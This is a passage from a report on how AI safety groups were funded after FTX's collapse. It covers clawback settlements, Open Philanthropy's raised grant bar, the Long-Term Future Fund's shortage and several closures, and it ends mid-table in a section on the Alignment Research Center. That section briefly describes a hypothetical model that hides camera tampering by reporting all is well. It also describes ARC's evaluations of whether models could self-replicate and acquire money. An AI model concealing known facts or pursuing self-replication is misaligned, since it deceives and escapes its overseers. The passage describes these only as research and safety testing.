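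Many small groups had a practical advantage, because recovering their grants might not be worth the legal fees. A commenter on *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) put the rates of the estate's junior lawyers at $750 to $1,000 an hour. At $750 an hour, 40 hours of work would cost as much as a $30,000 grant. Winning a case against a group with almost no money left might also bring in very little.

### What the estate recovered

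*FTX Examiner Report*, a post that draws on Open Philanthropy's legal team, describes the findings of an examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024. FTX's companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations. The bankruptcy estate's lawyers pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. No one outside the estate knew the cut-off, and many recipients of less than $50,000 had received letters asking for repayment.

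Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruist organisations, reached one of the largest settlements with the FTX estate. Robinson, who ran the American charity, announced in December 2023 that the two had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The American charity paid $22.54 million and the British one $4.25 million. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. Habryka had drawn attention to the American settlement in *Habryka's quick takes* while it was still awaiting court approval.

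About $750,000 of the American charity's FTX money had been meant for the Long-Term Future Fund, so the settlement could have hurt young alignment groups indirectly. Effective Ventures said it would not use new donations for the payment and that its projects wouldn't have to find any more money. It also decided to turn those projects into separate organisations over the next year or two. Robinson said the events of 2022 had made the downsides of keeping them together much clearer.

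Lightcone is too old for the cohort, because its team had run the forum LessWrong since 2017, but its case is the best record of what a legal fight cost. It had received about $4 million in grants and had spent or committed almost all of it when FTX failed. It offered the estate a settlement of less than $1 million, which the estate rejected without a counter-offer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate sued Lightcone and its fiscal sponsor under fraudulent transfer law on 13 May 2024. The estate sought about $5 million, which covered the grants and a property deposit that FTX had paid.

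They later settled. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wrote in the fundraising appeal *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone had returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% on lawyers. Jaan Tallinn and a sister organisation of his fund provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance. Tallinn expected to withhold half of any future grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, so Lightcone would have to win about $2.6 million in recommendations before it received full grants again. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence.

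On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain records of the Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million and any related contracts. Bloomberg Law reported no demand for repayment, and no outcome appears to be public.

Other recipients settled quietly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX money after talks with the estate, and the Alignment Research Center also gave back its grant. In November 2024 the estate filed a last round of lawsuits against recipients who had not settled. It filed more than thirty within a few days, according to the technology writer Molly White, including several against non-profits and political committees. The estate probably filed then because an estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims.

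### What the cohort lost

The Alignment Research Center's $1.25 million is the only confirmed loss among the cohort's known grants. The total would be about $8.8 million if the Center for AI Safety also had to repay everything and the five grants on the public list were never paid or had to be returned. The true figure is probably between the two, but it could be higher because the list omits more than 120 regrants from before July 2022 and most of the grants the fund made afterwards.

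Groups had hoped for much more. The fund awarded about $20 million for AI in its first four months, a rate of $60 million a year, which is more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. The cohort's share of future grants is hard to estimate. At that rate, the groups would have received about $5 million a year if their share had stayed at the 8% on the public list, or more than $16 million if it had matched their $8.8 million of the roughly $32 million the fund had awarded by August. These estimates leave out new groups the fund might have helped to start and the possibility that its grantmaking would have slowed after a busy first few months.

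The threat of clawback also hurt groups before anyone had to repay anything. Suppose the hypothetical group in the first section had six months' runway, $200,000 of which came from FTX. A careful director would have left the FTX money untouched until the estate made its intentions clear, leaving the group with a little over three months' runway. Even when the examiner's findings came out, a year and a half after the bankruptcy, a group with a grant of this size couldn't tell whether the estate would try to recover the money. Open Philanthropy invited some affected groups to ask it for help.

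## Open Philanthropy: the pause of November 2022 and the higher bar

Groups that lost FTX money were likely to turn next to Open Philanthropy, which gave more to AI safety in 2022 than the other three funders combined. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. But as FTX failed, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, announced that it would pause most new longtermist grants while it decided how far to raise its funding bar.

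### The pause and its exceptions

The pause covered new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky expected it to last about a month, and thought many delayed applicants would probably get their money within three months.

Open Philanthropy promised to honour its existing commitments and to give core grantees what they needed to avoid serious disruption. It would still make new grants, especially small ones, if they were urgent and seemed very likely to clear the new bar. Its open calls kept accepting applications, but staff mostly stopped evaluating them. Established grantees' funding was therefore fairly secure, while first-time applicants usually had to wait.

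FTX's collapse was only one reason for raising the bar. Its former grantees would now add to the requests Open Philanthropy received, but the field and Open Philanthropy's spending were already growing. Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen with the stock market. According to Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023), the assets lost almost half their value during 2022, and Open Philanthropy had already cut a planned $500 million for global health charities to $350 million. The bar would probably have risen even if FTX had survived, though less suddenly.

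Open Philanthropy gave the cohort at least $10 million in grants dated November 2022, the month the pause began, and about $800,000 in grants dated December. Staff had probably come close to approving most of the November grants before FTX failed, so a few weeks' difference in timing could matter a great deal to a group.

Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023, about a month after it had stopped applying. It lasted six or seven weeks, although the public statements implied more than ten.

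### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

Open Philanthropy gave staff guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject, but had no exact measure of its bar. To revise the guidance, it ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, plus some made by FTX's funders. Team leaders ranked their own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to their judgement. Their basic test was to ask which of two grants they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky later thought impact per dollar was a better test, and suspected most of them had used it anyway.

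Staff sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately. The first $1 million might do much more good than the second, so the two parts could end up far apart on the list.

The next step was a yearly budget. Karnofsky estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last between 20 and 50 years. The standard formula for spending down an invested sum in equal yearly amounts is

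yearly spending ÷ starting capital = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the yearly return after inflation and n is the number of years. With a 5% return, Open Philanthropy could spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. On $1 billion, that is $80 million or $55 million a year. The choice between 20 and 50 years therefore mattered less than it might seem.

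The share of the capital that would go to longtermist work mattered more. Such work had received about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022, and Karnofsky assumed a future share of 30% to 50%. He settled on a budget at which spending roughly twice as much would use up the money in 20 years.

Finally, Open Philanthropy divided the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1, and compared the cost of funding every grant down to each tier with the budget. It chose, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

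| Tier | Share of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist grants, by value | Decision under the new bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | about 40% | fund |
| 5 | about 30% | fund under some conditions |
| Below 5 | about 30% | reject |

Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the past money would still qualify, which amounts to funding half of tier 5. He stressed that the other 45% hadn't gone to bad grants.

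These percentages are a poor guide to a small group's chances, because a few large grants made up much of the total. Haydn Belfield, a reader of Karnofsky's announcement, counted 142 longtermist grants from the period, worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up more than half of that, and one grant of $38.9 million to a policy research centre made up a sixth. Moving that one grant across the bar would have changed the percentages more than moving dozens of small ones.

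### How a higher bar shrinks grants

A group could clear the new bar and still be refused most of the money it requested. For example, a group might ask for $1 million for the coming year, with $400,000 to pay its two founders and $600,000 to pay three more researchers. If Open Philanthropy's staff put the founders' pay in tier 3 and the researchers' pay in tier 6, only the $400,000 would clear the bar.

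The group receives $1 million under the old bar, because both parts qualify, but only $400,000 under the new one. At its planned spending of about $83,000 a month, that would last less than five months, so it has to give up the new researchers. A group whose first dollar falls in tier 6 gets nothing under the new bar.

The same example shows how total giving could hold steady while each applicant faced a harder test. A funder with $4 million a year might give $1 million to each of four groups like this one. If another funder then collapses and six more identical groups apply, the best use of the $4 million is to give each of the ten groups its first $400,000. The funder gives away as much as before, but each of the original four groups loses 60% of its grant.

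Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving to stay flat or rise because there were now many more good projects that nobody else was funding. By Belfield's count, about $129 million of the $235 million in past grants would still clear the higher bar. To keep its giving flat over the next 18 months, Open Philanthropy would have to find about $106 million of other grants that qualified. Karnofsky also expected it to end support for more groups than usual, though it generally tried to give them time to plan.

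### Calls to publish the tiers and spend faster

In the highest-rated comment on the announcement, someone connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. The commenter argued that founders would then know what they had to beat and that other donors could fill the gaps. Without this information, the commenter was more hesitant to start groups that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams than ones that would depend on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning.

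Other readers thought people would mistake a tier for a judgement of a whole organisation, when it applied to a single grant and often rested on private information. Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would need to ask 100 to 120 grantees for permission, and that many would want to dispute their rankings first. Several leaders volunteered to have their tiers published, including Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone. Jonas Vollmer offered the same for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for students, then withdrew the offer because he expected people to misread the tiers.

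Some readers suggested telling each grantee its tier privately. This would have avoided most of the objections and helped small groups more than a public list would have. A director who knew that the group's last grant was in tier 5 could have begun looking for other donors months before the money ran out. Wildeford believed that Open Philanthropy didn't tell grantees their tiers.

Readers of Open Philanthropy's announcement of the pause also disagreed about how much it should spend. One urged it to increase its longtermist spending considerably for about a year, arguing that if the shortage was temporary, cutting off good projects would waste work that a new donor might later have paid for and could discourage people from founding anything else. Another replied that new donors might never appear, that FTX's support didn't prove a project was good, and that giving projects three months of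 funding to wind down might be a better use of the money. A third thought a funder that expects its bar to fall later should lower it now, but that a large and unexpected loss should still raise it somewhat.

After Open Philanthropy announced the new bar, two readers questioned its plan to make the money last 20 to 50 years, arguing that it made little sense to fund alignment research slowly if very powerful AI might arrive within 20. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that Open Philanthropy might want extra money shortly before such AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to fund. He said that even a 10% to 25% chance of AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back. He also said that lower-ranked grants could justify faster spending if they were good enough, but Open Philanthropy had looked over the list and didn't think they were.

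His argument makes sense for a foundation, which can keep its money invested and spend it later. It is less convincing for a small group, because a research team that breaks up for lack of money may never get back together.

### The call for FTX grantees

Open Philanthropy held a separate call for applications from people and groups affected by FTX's failure. It invited those who hadn't received all the money FTX had promised them, those who wanted to set FTX money aside for its creditors, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted. It kept the form short and told applicants to attach what they had sent to the Future Fund rather than write anything new. Staff aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases.

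Staff would judge applications to the call by the same standard as any other longtermist request, though they would give some weight to stability, and they expected to turn down perhaps a sizeable fraction. One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing the grants. A staff member said Open Philanthropy didn't expect to. Another reader pointed out that such a promise could make lawsuits more likely, since creditors have more reason to sue a small group if a rich foundation will pay.

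Only part of the call's result is public. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees change careers, so some of the money helped people leave their projects rather than continue them. It listed its grants to organisations separately. One, which it said came from the call, gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. The two sums make about $1.1 million, but the total must be higher because Open Philanthropy said that many recipients appeared on other pages.

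Some of Open Philanthropy's grants to the cohort may also have replaced FTX money. The Future Fund listed a $95,000 regrant to Apart Research, and in December 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the group $89,000 for alignment hackathons. The amounts are similar and the timing fits, but the grants had different purposes, so this is only a guess.

### Grants to the cohort

Open Philanthropy spread its money unevenly across the cohort in 2022 and 2023, as the grants below show. It also supported MATS, FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists the center's two-year grant of $1.25 million. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

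| Group | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | general support |
| AI Safety Hub | September 2022 | $235,000 | startup costs |
| AI Safety Hub | November 2022 | $63,839 | its Safety Labs programme |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | general support |
| Apart Research | December 2022 | $89,000 | alignment hackathons |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 or 2023 | $1,433,000 | philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes |
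| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | general support |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | general support, as an exit grant |

Epoch AI, a borderline case for the cohort because it tracks trends in AI, received $1.96 million in June 2022.

The Center for AI Safety had the most varied experience of these groups. It had been FTX's largest known recipient in the cohort, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in the month FTX failed. Open Philanthropy also funded its philosophy fellowship, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4 million the following April. Six months later, Open Philanthropy gave it an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations, bringing the total for the four grants to almost $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's short description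 of the exit grant gives no reason for ending support, so it is unclear whether the higher bar was responsible. The year's notice fits Karnofsky's promise to give groups time to plan.

### A shortage of staff

Open Philanthropy had limited staff as well as limited money. The three people who had run its technical AI safety grants all left for other jobs in 2021. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) described taking over this work in the autumn of 2022 and soon spending all her time, until late January 2023, on grants to replace FTX money. She remained the only person working mainly on technical AI safety grants until October 2023. She hadn't had time to open an application form or to get to know the academics who might work on safety.

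Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount in the first nine or ten months of 2023. She thought it could readily double that figure with more staff. A group could therefore go unfunded in 2023 because nobody had time to evaluate it, even if its work would have cleared the bar.

Most of her grants went to groups founded in 2021 or later, or to research that had only recently become possible. But groups she already knew, or that someone she trusted recommended, had a clear advantage over groups that knew nobody at Open Philanthropy.

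Hiring was slow. In *AMA*, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) said it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants instead of doing research. They also said Open Philanthropy had replaced its "longtermist" heading with "global catastrophic risks" because people could care about AI and pandemics without accepting longtermism.

### From the pause to 2026

Karnofsky's forecast that giving would stay flat or rise proved right for AI safety, but not immediately. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* shows Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving falling by more than a third in 2023. Cotra's figures, which cover only technical work, show no such fall. The foundation's total giving rose from over $650 million in 2022 to over $750 million in 2023, according to Berger (2024) in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*.

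The increase came later. The table uses two measures, because Open Philanthropy reported its AI giving differently in different years.

| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $25 million | |
| 2023 | about $25 million by October | |
| 2024 | $40 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | over $130 million expected | $351 million |
| 2026 | | over $1 billion expected |

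The narrower figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Open Philanthropy (2025), and the broader ones from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, which reflected its growing work with other donors. Those donors gave over $200 million through it that year, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

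In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The latest support for Redwood Research, one of the groups in the cohort, is more than $70 million over two years, compared with a $10.7 million grant in 2022. The largest AI safety grant in the foundation's history, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

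Decisions have become faster too. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute he founded to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. It still expects to reject many good proposals, and says its main constraint is staff time.

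Open Philanthropy now argues that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. This part of its case for speed resembles the one its critics made in 2023. That gives the critics some support, but it also fits Karnofsky's plan to save money until AI was closer and the best uses were clearer. Groups that had closed in the meantime couldn't benefit from the later funding.

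Coefficient Giving is also preparing for new donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's estimate that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend partly on those companies' own value. That dependence would also expose alignment groups to the kind of market fall that helped raise the bar in 2022.

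## The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage and the end of AI Safety Support

The Long-Term Future Fund gave less to AI safety in 2022 than any of the other three funders, but it was often the first to pay for something new. It took applications at any time, for almost any work that might reduce risks to humanity's future. In 2023 it ran short of money, and the charity AI Safety Support gave up while waiting for the fund's decision.

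### Part-time managers and small grants

The fund belonged to EA Funds, whose only full-time employee was Caleb Parikh. About five part-time managers chose the grants. Most worked on AI safety or similar problems in their main jobs, and the fund thought this made them better judges. They could claim $60 an hour, though many volunteered, according to a fundraising post by Parikh and the fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch (Parikh and Linch, 2023).

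Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she wrote that her biggest change was to accept applications at any time instead of in three fixed rounds a year. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. It also created much more work. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

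The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023. That is about 20 grants a month, averaging $37,000, though a few large grants raise the average. Of the first 93 grants in the report's main table, which run from January to June 2022, half were for $20,000 or less. The smallest was $800 for a master's degree admission fee, and the largest was $401,537 for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

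Most grants went to individuals, so the cohort got only a small part of the money. Its main public grants from late 2021 and 2022 were:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | late 2021 | $305,000 | a summer fellowship for people from other sciences |
| ALTER's founder, David Manheim | late 2021 | $70,000 | six months' salary, partly to set up ALTER |
| PIBBSS | June 2022 | $180,200 | more fellows and a residency |
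| MATS | June 2022 | $316,000 | an eight-week research programme |
| Alignment Research Center | July 2022 | $72,000 or $54,543 (the fund gives both figures) | a retreat for winners of a research contest |

The managers made some of these decisions with little investigation. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) explained that the fund backed PIBBSS mainly because strong mentors had agreed to take part, despite a worry that the fellows would leave the field afterwards. Oliver Habryka didn't look deeply into Manheim's grant, because a research institute at Oxford would have paid Manheim if it could.

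### Why answers came late

In early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received about 90 applications a month. It asked its managers to work at least five hours a week, though many worked less. Five managers each working five hours a week would have had a combined total of about 70 minutes per application.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants had an answer within 29 days. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Usually one manager evaluated an application and Bergal then checked it, so applications could also be held up waiting for her. She apologised for the delays and accepted a fair share of the blame.

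FTX's collapse made them worse. More people applied, and each decision was harder because applicants had fewer alternatives. At least one manager was also too busy with the aftermath to do much else. Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

One reader, Joel Becker, asked why the fund struggled to hire managers when the FTX Future Fund had easily recruited more than 100 regrantors. Bergal replied that regrantors choose which projects to support and when, whereas her managers had to work through a queue of applications. Adam Gleave, for example, had left the fund but was now a regrantor elsewhere. Bergal had tried hiring people she considered weaker, but she couldn't rely on their summaries and ended up reading the applications herself.

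Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, thought the lack of time also affected which projects got money. Managers relied on people they knew and on other people's impressions, so newcomers from outside effective altruism were easy to miss. New organisations with large budgets took longest to evaluate, which made the fund more likely to support individuals. Managers also relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant.

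### Why four funders were not four independent sources

A group that Open Philanthropy rejected might encounter the same opinion at the Long-Term Future Fund, where it would also be asking for some of the same money.

In late 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $1,417,000 and Open Philanthropy granted $2,583,000. The two grants total exactly $4 million, so Open Philanthropy probably chose its amount to reach that figure. In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money according to Zhang and Parikh, or about 45% according to Bergal and colleagues. It also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

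If a group had received $100,000 from each of the four funders, a quarter of its money would have come directly from Open Philanthropy. Including Open Philanthropy's share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, the total would have been about 35%.

The funders shared people too. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021 and chaired the Long-Term Future Fund as a volunteer. Her supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds. Habryka managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and was also a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When AI Safety Camp, an older research programme, applied to both funds, he was its main evaluator at each.

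Despite these links, the Long-Term Future Fund had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy hadn't come across, according to Zabel. Its managers disagreed about alignment research and sometimes funded work they doubted. Habryka wasn't excited about the direction of Alexander Turner's research, but gave him $220,000 for a year of it because Turner's earlier work had produced more insight than Habryka had expected.

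But the funders were likely to become stricter at the same time, so a group with several funders could lose one and then find the others harder to persuade. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants after FTX failed, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its own because the field as a whole had less money. Under the new standard, the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

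### The shortage of 2023

The fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 left, enough for one month. Donations had fallen, which Zhang and Parikh blamed partly on lower prices for technology stocks and cryptocurrency and partly on other organisations seeking help after FTX collapsed. The fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard.

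At the same time, the Long-Term Future Fund was trying to separate from Open Philanthropy. In August, *EA Funds organisational update* announced that Bergal would step down as chair and that Open Philanthropy would match other people's donations instead of giving a fixed sum. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 they gave, up to $3.5 million. Both sides wanted small projects to depend less on one funder and feel freer to disagree with it.

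EA Funds put the gap at $1 million a month, but this was the amount the fund wanted to spend. It expected donations of about $120,000 a month, which matching would raise to $360,000. The remaining shortfall was

$1,000,000 − $360,000 = $640,000 a month

or $3.84 million over six months.

Under the match, the amount Open Philanthropy gave now depended on other donors, so the fund lost $3 for every $1 they withheld. The match also increased Open Philanthropy's share of the money in the short term, from less than half in 2022 to two-thirds if donors used the whole match.

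Zhang and Parikh set a target of $6.2 million for six months, including $200,000 for operating costs. By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million after matching. The fund could then spend about $550,000 a month, $450,000 a month short of its goal.

One reader suggested paying part of each grant immediately and the rest when more donations arrived. Zhang replied that researchers with only three months of funding would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that project leaders would struggle to hire anyone.

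By 21 December donors had used all of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million in matching funds, so they must have given at least $1.75 million themselves. Together that made at least $5.25 million, or 85% of the target. The fund had largely recovered, but too late for applicants who had needed an answer in the first half of the year.

### The end of AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support, which had been waiting for such an answer, was founded slightly too early to belong to the cohort. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn launched it in May 2020 and registered it in Australia that October. Without its $200,000 grant, the FTX Future Fund's publicly listed grants to the cohort total $865,000 rather than $1,065,000. AI Safety Support's closure is still the best-documented example of how the Long-Term Future Fund's delays affected a small group.

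The founders wanted to help people enter the field, especially those with no friends in it. They held online discussion days twice a month, advised newcomers by phone, matched them with mentors and helped grow a chat group for alignment researchers. Later the charity offered a newsletter, free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship. Its funding was uncertain from the beginning, and in November 2020 the founders were asking for small donations because a larger one hadn't arrived.

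The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund also awarded Hepburn $80,000 for the health coaching in February 2022. These grants total $505,000 and came from three of the four main funders.

AI Safety Support later applied to the Long-Term Future Fund again but ran out of money before the fund made a decision. In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn described losing sleep over the wait and worrying that another email might annoy the person who would decide whether Hepburn kept the job.

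Another donor could have funded the charity for a year but hesitated, mainly because the Long-Term Future Fund hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the Fund had money but had some concern about the charity. Hepburn didn't know enough to correct that assumption.

On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced an indefinite pause and said the work had stopped some time before. A few days later Hepburn learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money, and that it would already have rejected a weaker application. The charity's request was therefore probably among the 40% on hold. If the fund had explained this sooner, Hepburn could have told the other donor, and the charity might then have had a year's funding.

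Hepburn gave both burnout and lack of funds as reasons for stopping, and said more money wouldn't help by then. Even with a full grant, Hepburn wouldn't have wanted to be running the charity the next time it needed to raise money. A commenter disagreed, saying that as far as they knew the cause was "100%" lack of funding, since people who don't get paid tend to leave.

Hepburn's account is more convincing because it is first-hand and explains why a late offer would have failed. But the commenter was partly right, since the long wait for money contributed to the burnout. A prompt rejection might have been better than silence because it would have let Hepburn make other plans.

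Hepburn later proposed fixed rounds with firm deadlines, arguing that applicants cope better with a long wait than with an unpredictable one. A median reply time doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited slightly longer than the median can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in months. Someone from the fund objected that many of its best grants needed a very quick decision, while other applications took much longer to evaluate. Hepburn thought different funders should handle the two kinds of application.

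After the closure, several people told Hepburn about bad experiences with the fund. Some had received grants but never applied again. Hepburn began to think the fund might do more harm than good. These accounts came mostly from people with a reason to get in touch, so they don't show how common such experiences were.

After its main programme ended, the Australian charity kept supporting several other projects. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* still listed it in June 2026, with revenue of $5.7 million, though much of that may belong to projects the charity sponsors. The chat group also continued, and AI Safety Quest, a volunteer network, took on some of the work with newcomers. Hepburn started Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects.

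### The new funders of 2023

Lightspeed Grants offered some of the speed and clear deadlines that Hepburn wanted. Lightcone ran it, using the S-Process and mostly Jaan Tallinn's money. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced a budget of $5 million and invited requests for between $5,000 and $5 million. Lightspeed received about 600, totaling roughly $150 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made by his usual standard, and thought he could have found more with more time.

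The round eventually distributed about $10 million. Hepburn praised how it communicated with applicants, but the round depended on a donor who already funded the field. It was also expensive to run. Habryka said Lightcone had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time on it, while also dealing with the FTX estate's legal claim. He thought running further rounds would cost about $500,000 a year.

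Manifund revived the FTX Future Fund's regranting model. The organization grew out of Manifold Markets, a forecasting company that the Long-Term Future Fund had helped start with $200,000 in 2022. Manifund committed about $2 million in 2023, and by mid-2026 its regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, enough to test an idea but not to employ a team. The three-year total would have covered about five months of the Long-Term Future Fund's spending at its early 2023 rate.

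The Foresight Institute also started an AI safety fund of just over $1 million a year. Nonlinear, one of the cohort groups, set up a funding network that attracted about 500 applications, though it is unclear how much its members gave.

Lightspeed, Manifund and Foresight together provided roughly $13 million in 2023, some of it for work other than AI. The FTX Future Fund had awarded $20 million for AI alone in its first four months, so the new funders replaced only part of the money the field had lost. A group that needed a year's salaries would probably still have to turn to one of the older funders. AI Safety Camp raised $57,000 through Manifund and $5,000 from a private donor, which was enough for a cheaper version of its programme.

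Small groups could still run out of money after the worst of the shortage. Arkose, which introduced experienced professionals to AI safety, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. *Arkose is closing* describes a year of applications to all the major funders of such work and several minor ones. The funders gave little or no feedback, and Arkose closed for lack of money.

### The fund closes in 2026

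The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, although it still had about $3.7 million. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that many other funders now supported similar work and that the fund's managers had other projects they thought more valuable. He also disliked shaping his choices around the legal and reputational risks to the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Parikh, Robinson and Howie (2025) had announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the centre would absorb EA Funds.

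About three-quarters of the remaining money was for existing applicants and other projects, much of it through *Lightcone Commons*, a new platform that Habryka runs using the S-Process. Habryka is again among those choosing the grants, and the platform's first donors include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortunes the Long-Term Future Fund depended on in 2021.

The other quarter went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads full-time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes grants usually under $150,000, with applications always open. The new fund promises quick and reliable answers but hasn't yet set a deadline for them. It plans to publish its first figures by the end of 2026.

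## The Alignment Research Center: FTX money returned, then a division in two

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned $1.25 million of FTX money and still grew quickly in 2023, whereas AI Safety Support could not survive one late funding decision. ARC had spent little of the FTX grant, its founder was well known, and two other large grants arrived at about the time FTX failed.

### The founder and the two lines of work

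Paul Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) described it as a non-profit for intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He wrote in *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* that he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more theoretical work.

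ARC's first report was about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. For example, a model guarding a vault might detect that a thief has tampered with the camera but still report that all is well because the picture looks normal. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* describes the goal as finding a method that makes a model communicate such knowledge honestly.

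The second line of work was testing models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes ran the team that did this, ARC Evals, which mainly tested whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, earn money and make more copies of itself. Researchers gave the model a task, such as installing an open-source language model, and tools for running code and using a browser. A program then repeatedly prompted the model for its next action. The researchers carried out the action and sent back the result, unless the action could do harm, in which case they simulated the result. When a model sent an email, for instance, they intercepted it and one of them wrote the reply.

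Even the best public models at the time failed at fairly basic steps. The team warned that its tests weren't yet robust, partly because it hadn't trained the models further to fix their weaknesses, so a failure didn't prove that a model lacked the ability.

Intellispect lists 8 ARC employees in 2022, and Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists 28 in 2023. Tax forms count everyone employed during the year, so the 2023 figure may exceed the number working there at any one time. The theory side hired only two people in 2023 and hosted five visiting researchers, which suggests most of the growth was in evaluations.

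### Income from 2021 to 2023

The table combines funders' own records with the grants that Cause IQ lists. It includes money for the evaluation team from the Future of Life Institute, as recorded in the institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023). The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Founders Pledge is a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away.

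| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
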